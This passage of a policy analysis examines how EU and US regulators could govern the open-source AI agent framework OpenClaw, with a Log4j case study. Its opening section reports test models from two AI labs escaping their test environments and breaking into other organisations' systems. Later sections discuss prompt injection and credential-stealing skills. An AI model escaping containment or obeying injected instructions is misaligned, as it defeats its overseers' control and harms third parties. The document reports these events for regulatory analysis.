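### The information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its powers in response to incidents unrelated to OpenClaw. During the summer, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

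In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Nemko Digital, the Commission asked about protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor a model's use after release. The monitoring question is most relevant to OpenClaw, since a provider would have to monitor agents in people's homes, among other uses.

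In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the incidents. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented this as a test of whether the Act covers such cases.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, therefore told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply" to these incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. In the official's view, this had happened when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, which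 hosts AI models and has customers in Europe.

Scannell's reading fits the exemption better, because an escape is hard to describe as putting a product on the market. However, the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That wording helps the Commission, but the companies can answer that the duty begins only when they supply that model, and a court may have to decide.

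No investigation had formally opened by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The argument about testing matters less for OpenClaw because its users normally run it on models that are already for sale, so the exemption would not protect the provider. It would be harder to decide whether a few thousand badly configured agents can do enough harm for it to count as systemic.

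The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but regulators can use consumer protection law to obtain information instead. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission sent both companies demands for documents on safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Axios.

### Identifying API customers

Authorities could also require providers to find out who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule for cloud companies, which would have required them to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Some AI companies have introduced checks even though they have no general legal duty to do so. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through the API.

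An API provider could check a customer's identity when they ask for a key. It would verify their name and address, keep a record, and apply any later suspension to the person, not just the account. Someone suspended for attacking websites could then not return with a new email address. An authority with the necessary legal power could also ask the provider who was behind an attack.

Identifying customers would do less about the problems that worried the Dutch and Hong Kong authorities. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the account holder, who would pass an identity check. Attackers can also use other people's API keys, the kind of secret that most of the malicious skills on ClawHub were designed to steal. In that case, identity records would lead investigators to the victim of the theft.

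Resellers are another gap, because a company can buy access under its own name and pass on requests from thousands of people. Anthropic's terms restrict this for Claude Code by requiring each user of a hosted copy to sign in with their own account or key. A law could require resellers to identify their customers, but it would be hard to enforce against a reseller abroad.

A legislator could spare small customers, including most hobbyists, by requiring checks only above a certain volume of use. But volume is a poor guide to harm. The agent that cancelled a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list would not have needed many requests. It would be more sensible to check only customers who want models with strong hacking abilities, because the burden would then depend on the danger.

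### An illustration with assumed numbers

If the model providers that agree to cut OpenClaw off account for a share *s* of all its use, and a fraction *r* of that use moves to other models, OpenClaw's total use falls by *s*(1 − *r*).

If one provider with 30% of the use complies, its customers can choose another model, and perhaps 90% of that use moves. Total use then falls by 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. If several providers with a combined 70% comply at the same time, fewer good alternatives remain, and perhaps only 60% moves. Total use then falls by 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. The combined share is little more than twice the single provider's, but the effect is over nine times as large. An authority may therefore do better not to ask if it can persuade only one provider.

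Figures for *s* are scarce. Yu (2026), in *从“认知中介”到“行动节点”*, a paper from Beijing Normal University, says that Chinese models already consumed more tokens in the OpenClaw ecosystem than foreign ones. If this were true worldwide, *s* would be below one half even if every provider outside China complied. With an *r* of 60%, total use would then fall by less than 20%. But Yu gives no numbers and takes the claim from a Chinese industry report of March 2026, which may mainly describe users in China. Tokens are also an imperfect measure, since two models can use very different amounts of text for the same task. The providers could supply better data, and the AI Office could ask for it.

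The formula measures use rather than harm, which is presumably what an authority cares about. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 users are attackers and that 70% of each group lose their provider. If 60% of the honest users who lose it switch to another, about 277 honest people stop using the agent. Attackers have a stronger reason to switch, and if 95% of those who lose their provider do so, the cut-off stops fewer than one attacker on average. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why suspending accounts that have done harm is likely to be better than cutting off everyone who uses a particular framework.

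### Open-weight models as a way round

The fraction *r* depends heavily on open-weight models. Someone who runs one on their own machine has no model provider that an authority could pressure, and the model's developer cannot take back copies already downloaded.

Open models used to be clearly worse than the best closed ones, but the strongest are now only a few months behind. These generally need much more memory than a home computer has, so most people who want one will rent it from a company that runs it for them. An authority can find that company too, but many companies can offer the same model, and a customer cut off by one can switch to another. Smaller models run on home computers but give weaker results. Nvidia's NemoClaw makes running a model at home easier, since a single command installs OpenClaw and Nvidia's own open models on the user's hardware.

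The value of a few months' lead depends on the task. If a new closed model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a few months' delay before attackers can run a similar model gives maintainers time to fix the most important flaws. The delay doesn't matter for a task like rescheduling a meeting, because last year's models can do that too.

Switching to a model run at home may also make some users less safe. A provider can filter requests and suspend an account that an attacker has taken over, but nobody does this for a home-run model. Small models may be easier to fool with hidden instructions. If a provider cut off careful users along with careless ones, some of them could be left with an agent that has the same access to their files but runs on a less reliable model.

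### Competition and privacy

A provider that restricts OpenClaw may be protecting its own products. Anthropic made its April change less than two months after Steinberger joined its competitor OpenAI, and subscribers could still use Claude Code. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source.

Some evidence supports the companies' stated reasons. Anthropic planned to apply the change to all outside frameworks, it left the API open, and a flat fee was a real mismatch for heavy automated use. Google's ban named Claude Code as well as OpenClaw, so it was not aimed only at open-source projects. The stated reasons may well be true, but the restrictions also suited the companies commercially, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives.

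If an authority asked for such restrictions, it would give providers a respectable reason to exclude a competitor, much as it might with WhatsApp's terms. It could reduce this risk by describing the conduct it wants stopped instead of naming frameworks, so that the rule applies equally to Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. It could also require providers to give users a warning, a reason and an appeal. Google's users had none of these at first. The Digital Services Act would entitle a skill author on a large platform to all three, but it is far from certain that the Act covers a company that answers requests to a language model.

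The privacy objection is harder to answer. A provider that wants to catch hijacked agents has to examine what they send, which includes private emails and files. Some of this data belongs to people who never chose to use an agent, such as the accountant in the earlier example. Data protection authorities generally want companies to collect less of it and delete it sooner, while an authority that investigates misuse wants them to keep it.

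Customers who dislike monitoring can leave, and some will switch to a less scrupulous provider or one in another country. OpenClaw's list of alternatives to Claude includes three Chinese services. If a European authority pushed users towards those services, their data could end up in China, which is what Berlin's commissioner was trying to prevent when she reported DeepSeek's app.

Providers can limit the intrusion by using software to search for known attacks, such as the text of a skill that ClawHub has already removed, and storing only the matches. This would miss new attacks, but no employee would have to read the accountant's email.

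## Foundations as stewards: the EU Cyber Resilience Act applied to OpenClaw

Model providers can refuse an agent's requests, but they cannot change its code or default settings. OpenClaw's maintainers can change both, and since mid-2026 a foundation has employed some of them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a category for such bodies, called stewards, which have a few duties and face no fines.

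### The foundation and its backers

The OpenClaw Foundation is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities and similar non-profits, which may not pay out their earnings to private owners. Its stated purpose is to keep OpenClaw open, independent and under the MIT licence. Six of its first ten employees are engineers, and the other four work on partnerships, finance, community and recruitment. Volunteers continue to maintain the software alongside the staff.

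According to OpenClaw's announcement, the University of Michigan is the largest donor, and OpenAI is another major donor. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has a team working on OpenClaw that includes a core maintainer. Microsoft contributes code. The foundation works with more than 30 organisations in all, and runs councils on subjects such as how agents should identify themselves. It aims to be neutral ground for competing AI companies.

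Steinberger's position makes this neutrality harder to judge. He works for OpenAI, one of the foundation's donors, and according to the announcement he co-signed, he "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". If an authority wanted a default setting changed, it would write to the foundation, but Steinberger would probably decide.

### Contributor, steward or manufacturer

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. For open-source software, a person's duties depend on their role, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Obligations* (2026).

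The Act places no duties on contributors, meaning people who supply code to an open-source project that is not under their responsibility. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, and according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), responsibility lies with those who publish the software and have primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Almost all of the 933 people who contributed to version 2.0 therefore have no duties under the Act.

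An open-source software steward is a legal person, meaning an organisation with its own rights and duties, such as a company or a foundation. It must be "other than a manufacturer", and its purpose must be "systematically providing support on a sustained basis" for the development of specific open-source products "intended for commercial activities". It must also ensure the viability of those products.

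A manufacturer is anyone who develops products, or has them developed, and "markets them under its name or trademark", even if it doesn't charge for them. However, the Act applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Signs of commercial activity include charging for the product, selling support for more than it costs to provide, offering a platform through which the supplier makes money from other services, and requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility.

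Under the guidance, the Act also places no duties on an individual who offers free software without making money from it, even if that person controls every release. Steinberger was in this position in January 2026, when OpenClaw was spreading fastest. Only an organisation can be a steward, so regulators could hold no one responsible under the Act for the free version until the project had an organisation behind it.

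The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities to refer to the guidance to interpret the rules consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

### Whether the foundation is a steward

The foundation is a legal person, and the Act's definition of a steward does not depend on where its office is. However, Article 24, which sets out the duties of stewards, does not require a foreign steward to appoint a representative in the EU, so an authority would have to write to the foundation in the United States.

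The foundation's sustained support is easy to show. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give examples of such support, including hosting code, managing the platform where developers collaborate, and steering development. The foundation pays engineers and exists to look after OpenClaw in the long term.

It is less clear who has primary control. If Steinberger makes technical decisions on the foundation's behalf, the foundation has that control. If he makes them as part of his job at OpenAI, an authority could argue OpenAI shares the responsibility. This depends on his agreements with both organisations, which an authority should ask to see. For now the foundation is the more natural choice, because it presents itself as the project's steward and employs the chief architect.

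The software also has to be intended for commercial activities. Under the Act's recitals, this condition is met when a manufacturer builds a component into its own paid product and regularly contributes code or money to the component. Microsoft has a product built on OpenClaw and contributes code to the project, so the foundation could hardly argue that OpenClaw is only for hobbyists.

The foundation's income might still make it a manufacturer. Recital 15 lists donations that exceed a product's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but excludes donations accepted without the intention of making a profit. Under the guidance, according to Orrick, a donation link does not show an intention to profit even if the donations exceed the costs, but donations that work in practice as the price of the software or some of its functions may count as commercial. OpenAI's gift should therefore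 not make the foundation a manufacturer, unless donors get a version or feature that others cannot.

Recital 18 also protects the foundation. Development by a non-profit is not commercial if the organisation must spend all its earnings after costs on non-profit aims. An American charity should normally pass this test.

Selling services would carry more risk of making the foundation a manufacturer. The guidance allows an organisation to offer support or training separately without becoming one, but recital 15 mentions support priced above cost as a sign of commercial activity. If the foundation began to charge companies for help with OpenClaw, pricing it at cost would be safer. A commission on paid skills in ClawHub could also look like commercial activity, because the foundation would be making money through a platform.

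The foundation could become the manufacturer of one product and remain the steward of others. The Eclipse Foundation's *Update to the Stewards white paper* describes steward status as something to determine project by project and mentions that one organisation can have both roles. For example, a foundation that sold a hardened edition of OpenClaw could be the manufacturer of that edition and the steward of the free one.

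On the known facts, the OpenClaw Foundation is very probably a steward rather than a manufacturer. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* classifies the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V., two long-established open-source organisations, as stewards.

### What a steward must do

Article 24 gives stewards four main tasks:

- They must write and apply a security policy that encourages secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities, and the sharing of information about them.
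- They must cooperate with a market surveillance authority that wants to reduce the risks of the software, and show it the policy on a reasoned request.
- They must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that they are involved in developing the software.
- They must report severe security incidents that affect the systems they provide for development, and tell the affected users.

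The first duty would have been useful in early 2026. Li and colleagues found that OpenClaw then had no steering committee, no security response team and no required code review for skills. The foundation has since hired staff, and Tencent's security team now passes vulnerabilities directly to the project. Much of the policy may therefore record what people already do, but a written record still helps an authority check whether they keep doing it.

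Reports go to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. A manufacturer has to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability, and more details within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available or, for a severe incident, a month after the detailed notification. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* applies the 24-hour and 72-hour limits to stewards too.

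These duties fit an ordinary software flaw much better than they fit prompt injection. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include an agent's tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email. Because attackers can exploit this tendency in so many ways, the authorities would receive many reports about the same weakness if the foundation had to report every successful attack, and would learn nothing new if it reported the weakness only once.

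The reporting duties may not cover malicious skills at all. Li and colleagues report that, by later counts, the campaign Koi discovered on ClawHub had reached 1,184 skills. A skill that steals passwords is harmful in itself and need not exploit any flaw in OpenClaw. And because ClawHub distributes skills to users, it may not count as a system that the foundation provides for the development of OpenClaw. The foundation could then learn of a large attack on its users without having to report it under this Act, although it can do so voluntarily.

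### No fines and limited orders

Article 64 exempts stewards from administrative fines for any infringement of the Act. The exemption refers only to paragraphs 3 to 9, while the fines for failing to report are in paragraph 2. But the same sentence exempts small manufacturers that miss the 24-hour reporting deadline, which would be pointless if the exemption did not cover paragraph 2. A court would therefore most likely read it as covering all the fines.

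An authority can still order a steward to correct a breach of its own duties. For example, it could require the foundation to adopt a security policy if it had none, or to add vulnerability handling if the policy left that out.

The authority probably could not order the foundation to switch on sandboxing by default. The Act's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall apply to products on the market, and the free version of OpenClaw is not on the market in the Act's sense. The duty to cooperate gives the authority a reason to raise the matter and expect a serious answer, but the maintainers could cooperate fully and still keep their defaults.

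### Which duties have begun

Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most of the Act, including the security requirements for products, applies from 11 December 2027.

Sources disagree about when stewards must start reporting. LF Energy, an energy software group within the Linux Foundation, tells its projects that stewards have had to report since September 2026. ENISA, which runs the reporting platform, gives December 2027 in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Art. 24 CRA*, an annotated text by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives the same date as ENISA.

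The later date is almost certainly right. Article 71 brings forward Article 14, which contains the manufacturers' reporting duties, and a chapter on the bodies that assess products. It does not bring forward Article 24, which extends some of the reporting duties to stewards. As of early December 2026, the OpenClaw Foundation therefore has no duties in force under the Act and has a year to prepare.

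The Linux Foundation loses little by starting early. Its legal entities act as stewards for the projects they host and submit the reports themselves. Each project has to name its steward in its security file and tell the steward immediately if it learns of an exploited vulnerability. This spares volunteers from learning EU law, but it depends on a large organisation that can spread the cost over many projects. The OpenClaw Foundation would need someone on its small staff who can send a report within 24 hours, including at weekends.

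### Companies that build on the code

The Act places much heavier duties on companies that turn OpenClaw into a commercial product. The most prominent such product is Microsoft Scout, which Microsoft announced in 2026 as a set of agents that run continuously, have their own identity and use OpenClaw's technology, with added security controls for businesses.

Whether the Act covers Scout depends partly on where it runs. The Act covers software that users receive to run on their own systems. It generally does not cover a service that runs only on the supplier's servers, unless a product needs that service to perform one of its functions. Microsoft would fall under the Act for an installed Scout app and for the cloud functions it developed for that app. A company that only hosts OpenClaw on its own servers, as Kilo does, may fall outside the Act for that service. Another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive,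 covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies.

The manufacturer of a product covered by the Act must assess the product's security risks before selling it and address them in the design. On the basis of that assessment, the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale and must be secure in its default configuration. The manufacturer must also list the product's software components, provide security updates, and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. A manufacturer that fails to meet the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

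An authority has a power over defaults here that it lacks over the foundation. If Microsoft sold an installed agent that ran any command without approval or isolation, the authority could order Microsoft to correct the product and, if necessary, withdraw it. Microsoft could not defend the setting merely by saying that OpenClaw's maintainers had chosen it.

Nobody can remove prompt injection completely, and the Act does not require a product without any risk. But Orrick reports that a manufacturer may have to change a product's design, functions or intended purpose if the available measures are not enough. For an agent, this could mean reading email but not sending it, or asking a person before making a payment. Microsoft could not defend a product with too much risk by arguing that customers would find a safer one less attractive.

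Manufacturers must also check the components they use, even free ones that nobody has placed on the market. The recitals suggest looking at a component's history of security updates, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities, and carrying out extra tests. According to the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer is responsible for its own product, including the open-source components inside it, but not for each component's separate compliance. A manufacturer that builds on OpenClaw therefore cannot simply blame it for a flaw that reaches customers.

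If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maintainers and fix the vulnerability in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation with them. Microsoft already contributes to OpenClaw voluntarily, but from December 2027 it would have to share such fixes even if it fell out with the foundation.

The reporting duty already covers products that manufacturers sold before the Act applied, but the security requirements cover such a product only if someone substantially modifies it after 11 December 2027. Adding functions that raise the risk would count as a substantial modification, and this should happen often with agents. Under the guidance, however, such a change does not oblige the manufacturer to make the whole older product meet the requirements.

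Technical standards are also late. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its product meets the corresponding requirements. In July 2026 the EU had not yet recognised any such standard for this Act, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

A company can be a manufacturer even if it gives its software away. Under the guidance, a supplier places free software on the market if it uses the software to make money from its other products. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw and a protected environment on the user's own hardware, and Nvidia sells such hardware. An authority could argue that NemoClaw helps Nvidia sell chips. Nvidia could answer that it merely supports an open project that also runs on other hardware. The outcome would depend on how closely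 the software and the sales are connected.

### What reaches people who install the free version

Someone who downloads OpenClaw from the project's website gets none of the guarantees that a manufacturer has to give. The foundation is not allowed to put the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, on software that it supports only as a steward. GitHub does not become a distributor just by hosting the code, and the user has no duties under the Act.

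Free users can still benefit indirectly. If Microsoft found a vulnerability while checking Scout, it would have to tell the maintainers, who could fix the main copy for everyone. This may be the Act's most useful effect on OpenClaw, because it makes companies with large security teams share what they learn about code that volunteers also maintain.

However, manufacturers only have to share fixes for vulnerabilities in the component, not every protection they build around it. If Microsoft runs OpenClaw inside a closed-off environment, it does not have to share that environment, and a home user's agent will still have access to the whole account. Li and colleagues compared eight agent frameworks and found none that both ran mainly on the user's machine and was secure enough for a large company. The Act may well improve the commercial versions faster than the free one.

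Forks add another gap, because a fix in OpenClaw's main copy reaches a fork only if the fork's developers adopt it. A company that sells a fork is a manufacturer under the Act, but an individual who publishes a free one as a hobby has no duties. Much the same applies to skills. The author of a calendar skill is outside the Act if they give it away and make no money from it, but may be a manufacturer if they sell it.

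Nobody knows how many people use OpenClaw through commercial products and how many run free copies. According to OpenClaw's announcement, people create 4.5 million new agents a week. This is hard to reconcile with the three million monthly users reported in spring, unless its user base grew enormously or people create many agents and soon abandon them. Neither figure separates commercial products from free copies.

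The Act also lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software. Developers, users or companies that depend on a project could have it assessed and show others the result. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026), from an open-source compliance group, argues that attestations would help manufacturers check components and bring projects long-term funding. For OpenClaw, an attestation could cover a particular version with sandboxing switched on, so home users could choose a safer copy. It would need frequent renewal because the code changes quickly.

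### The AI Act and the missing provider

The Dutch government's answer on OpenClaw left open how the AI Act's exemption for open-source software works. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but the Act still covers systems placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, practices it prohibits, and systems with transparency duties, such as those that deal directly with people.

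The exemption removes few duties, because most of the Act's duties for AI systems fall within these exceptions. An open-source agent that only sorts its owner's files would be subject to few duties even without the exemption. An agent that writes to strangers may have to make clear that they are dealing with AI, whatever its licence.

First, though, someone has to be the agent's provider. Under the AI Act, a provider is a person who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself. To count as an AI system, the software must be able to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as text or decisions.

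OpenClaw's code cannot do this until somebody connects it to a model. The foundation can therefore argue that it publishes a component and does not provide an AI system. An authority could reply that OpenClaw has hardly any use without a model, and that its developers designed it to become a working agent as soon as the user adds one. This is a fair point about the software's purpose, but the foundation's argument is probably stronger, because the foundation neither chooses the model nor supplies the finished combination. The model's developer has its own duties under the Act, but these do not automatically make it the provider of everything that customers build.

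That leaves whoever combines the agent software with a model. If Microsoft supplies Scout and a model together under its own name, Microsoft is the provider. If an employer connects OpenClaw to a model to rank job applicants, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system, because the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The free licence does not exempt the employer. Even if OpenClaw's developers never intended it for recruitment, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

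A private user who connects OpenClaw to a model at home is much harder to classify under the AI Act. They have assembled a system for their own use, but they do not normally put it into service under their own name or trademark. They are not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. It would be strange if pasting in an API key gave someone the duties of a software company. But if neither the user nor the foundation is the provider, nobody has to design the agent so that the accountant knows whether a person or an AI is writing.

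The foundation could solve much of this practical problem, without settling the legal one, by having OpenClaw add a short notice to messages that an agent sends to people other than its user. Users could remove the notice, but most would presumably leave it.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The employer would then need, among other things, a risk management system, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. If the Cyber Resilience Act also covered the product, the authority responsible for the AI Act would supervise both sets of rules. Orrick says the Commission may publish guidance on how the two Acts fit together.

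### Whether the duties are too light

Open-source organisations campaigned for a lighter regime while the EU was negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* describes how they helped secure the steward category. Mike Milinkovich, head of the Eclipse Foundation, was generally pleased with the outcome.

Their best argument is that volunteers can leave. Steinberger nearly deleted OpenClaw because of the attention alone, and the threat of a fine for unpaid work could drive other maintainers away, which would work against the law's aim of improving security.

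Heavier duties could also discourage projects from forming foundations. A steward has to be an organisation, so a group of individuals who make no money from their software can avoid becoming one by staying informal. An authority would then lose the advantages of dealing with a foundation.

The argument that regulation drives projects abroad is weaker in this case. Fudan University's *The Global Expansion of Open-Source AI Agents and the EU’s Industrial Dilemma* (2026) describes how Steinberger moved to San Francisco when he joined OpenAI, and how American and Chinese companies quickly built on a project that had begun in Europe. But it does not attribute his move to EU regulation, and the job is a sufficient explanation. Moving also does little to avoid the Act, which applies to what people supply in the EU, wherever they live.

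The main argument against light duties is that the OpenClaw Foundation is very different from a typical group of volunteers. Its donors and partners include some of the world's richest companies, and they benefit from its work. OpenAI, for example, gains customers when people connect their agents to its models. If OpenAI published OpenClaw itself for free and earned money from those connections, an authority could plausibly treat the company as a manufacturer. Because a separate foundation publishes the code, OpenAI can donate money, employ the person who makes the technical decisions and sell model access without clearly taking on a manufacturer's duties for the free version.

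There were good reasons to create the foundation besides this legal advantage. Other companies would be less willing to contribute to a project that OpenAI owned, and users would have more reason to fear that it would favour OpenAI's models. But lawmakers wrote the exemption from fines with ordinary non-profits in mind, and it applies equally to stewards with powerful backers.

Fining the foundation would be a poor remedy, because the money would come out of the budget for maintainers. Looking at who controls the project would make more sense. If a company's employee decides what goes into each release and the company earns money from the result, the law could give that company some of a manufacturer's duties, including responsibility for safe defaults. Companies that only donate or contribute code should remain exempt, because these duties would give them a reason to stop.

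Authorities can also put pressure on the foundation under the present rules. Manufacturers have to check the components they use, and can themselves face large fines. If an authority found that the foundation was neglecting its security policy and published the finding, Microsoft and other companies that build on OpenClaw would have to take it into account. They could fix the problems themselves, pay the foundation to fix them, or move to another framework, and the foundation would have good reason to avoid losing them.

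## Duties on organisations that run the software: Log4j

A business that downloads OpenClaw for its own use has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. It may still have duties under other laws because of the data it holds, regardless of who wrote its software. American authorities relied on such duties in the winter of 2021–22, after the discovery of a dangerous flaw in Log4j, another free program without an accountable vendor.

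### A flaw in a free component

Log4j records events in Java software, such as logins and errors. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other programs. The fullest account of the flaw in Log4j is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major security incidents.

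In July 2013 a member of the open-source community submitted code for a feature that let Log4j look up data elsewhere while writing a log entry, and the maintainers accepted it. On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation that attackers could abuse the feature.

The attack was simple. Many websites record the name that a visitor types into a login form. An attacker could instead type an instruction for Log4j to look something up on the attacker's own server. Log4j would load code from that server, and the website's machine would run it. The attacker did not need a password. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10.

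The maintainers worked on a fix in public, as open-source projects often do. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on WeChat, and the foundation released a corrected version the next day. Researchers then found further flaws, so the maintainers released three more versions by 28 December. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

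Log4j had no customer list, and neither does OpenClaw. Log4j was harder to find than OpenClaw because it was often hidden inside products that an organisation had bought. None of the groups that told the Board they used lists of a product's components had found Log4j with one, although such lists should help in theory.

No authority appears to have penalised the maintainers. The Board concluded that an experienced security reviewer could have spotted the danger in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for such a review. The only reported sanction was against Alibaba, whose engineer had found the flaw. According to press reports, China's industry ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for being slow to report the flaw to the ministry. The Board could not verify the reason.

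### The emergency directive

On 17 December 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an order, *ED 22-02* (2021), that gave federal civilian agencies until 23 December to list every system that accepted input from the internet and check its software against a public list of products affected by the Log4j flaw. Where they found the flaw, they had to install a fix, apply a temporary protection, or take the software off the network. They also had to assume that attackers had already got in, and look for signs of them. By 28 December they had to report each affected application and what they had done about it.

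Like China's notices to state bodies, the directive relied on the government's control over its own computers. It also covered systems that contractors and cloud companies ran on an agency's behalf. It did not cover the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies or private companies' own systems. CISA later closed the directive and moved its requirements into a standing order on flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

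Compliance took a lot of staff time. One cabinet department told the Board it had spent 33,000 hours on Log4j, or about 16 years of work for one full-time employee. The Board also found that the effort delayed other important work, including fixing other flaws.

### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

CISA cannot give private companies such orders, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against many of them. On 4 January 2022, the FTC (2022) warned companies to find and update their copies of Log4j, and said it would "use its full legal authority" against those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. It said it would do the same over similar known flaws in the future. The FTC did not criticise the maintainers, whom it described as volunteers who often lack the resources to respond to incidents.

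The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Hunton's *FTC Puts Companies on Notice*, a law firm's summary, says the commission has long used this provision in data security cases. A company deceives its customers if it promises good security and does not provide it. Even without such a promise, poor security can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

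Financial institutions that the FTC regulates have a more specific duty. The Safeguards Rule, which implements the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, requires them to run a written programme to protect customer information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Patch Your Systems! Log4j Vulnerability Sparks a Warning From the FTC* (2022) notes that the rule requires them to assess applications that others have developed, which presumably includes open-source ones.

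### Equifax and reasonable security

The FTC cited Equifax, which keeps credit records on most American adults, in its warning. In March 2017 Equifax received an alert about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, another free project under the same foundation. Equifax's security team ordered staff to fix every affected system within 48 hours, but according to the FTC (2019), nobody checked that they had done so. One database remained vulnerable until July, when the team noticed suspicious traffic. By then attackers had stolen personal information about some 147 million people.

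Besides the missing patch, the FTC alleged that Equifax had stored administrators' passwords in plain text, had not separated its databases, and had no robust way of detecting intruders on its older systems. These failures let the attackers move from one database to many others and remain unnoticed for months. Equifax had promised reasonable safeguards in its privacy policy, so the FTC could allege deception as well as unfairness and a breach of the Safeguards Rule.

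Equifax settled in July 2019 with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 50 states and territories. It agreed to pay at least $575 million: $300 million into a fund for consumers, $175 million to the states and territories, and $100 million in penalties to the bureau. If the fund ran out, it would add as much as $125 million more. It also had to assess its security risks and have its board certify compliance every year, and let an outside assessor examine its security every two years. Because the company settled, no court decided whether its security had been unreasonable.

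The FTC would find it harder to obtain such a sum today. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not recover money for consumers through its usual route to federal court. The FTC can still seek orders requiring better security, and states can bring their own cases.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over Log4j in the almost five years since its warning, though it may have opened unannounced investigations. One likely reason is that it had no breach like Equifax's to pursue. When the Board finished its review in July 2022, it knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure and had found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but it also found that many organisations did not collect or report information about exploitation.

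### How much vulnerable code remained

The Board cited anecdotal reports from CISA that the FTC's warning led many organisations to act. This is plausible, but the same organisations were also reading alarming news and seeing attacks on their servers. The Board recommended that other regulators use their powers, as the FTC had, to get companies to follow CISA's advice. It also predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer.

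Later counts support that prediction. Sonatype, which runs the main public repository of Java components, found that 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were of vulnerable versions, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. The share had fallen to 13% almost three years after the disclosure. It was still 13% in 2025, when about 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads contained the flaw, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025). In the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% to 29%.

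Downloads are a rough measure of risk. An automated system may download the same old version hundreds of times, while a neglected server that has run since 2021 does not appear in the figures at all. Sonatype also sells tools for finding such problems. But Contrast Security, which monitors running software, got a similar result in late 2024: 12% of Java applications still used a vulnerable version, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*

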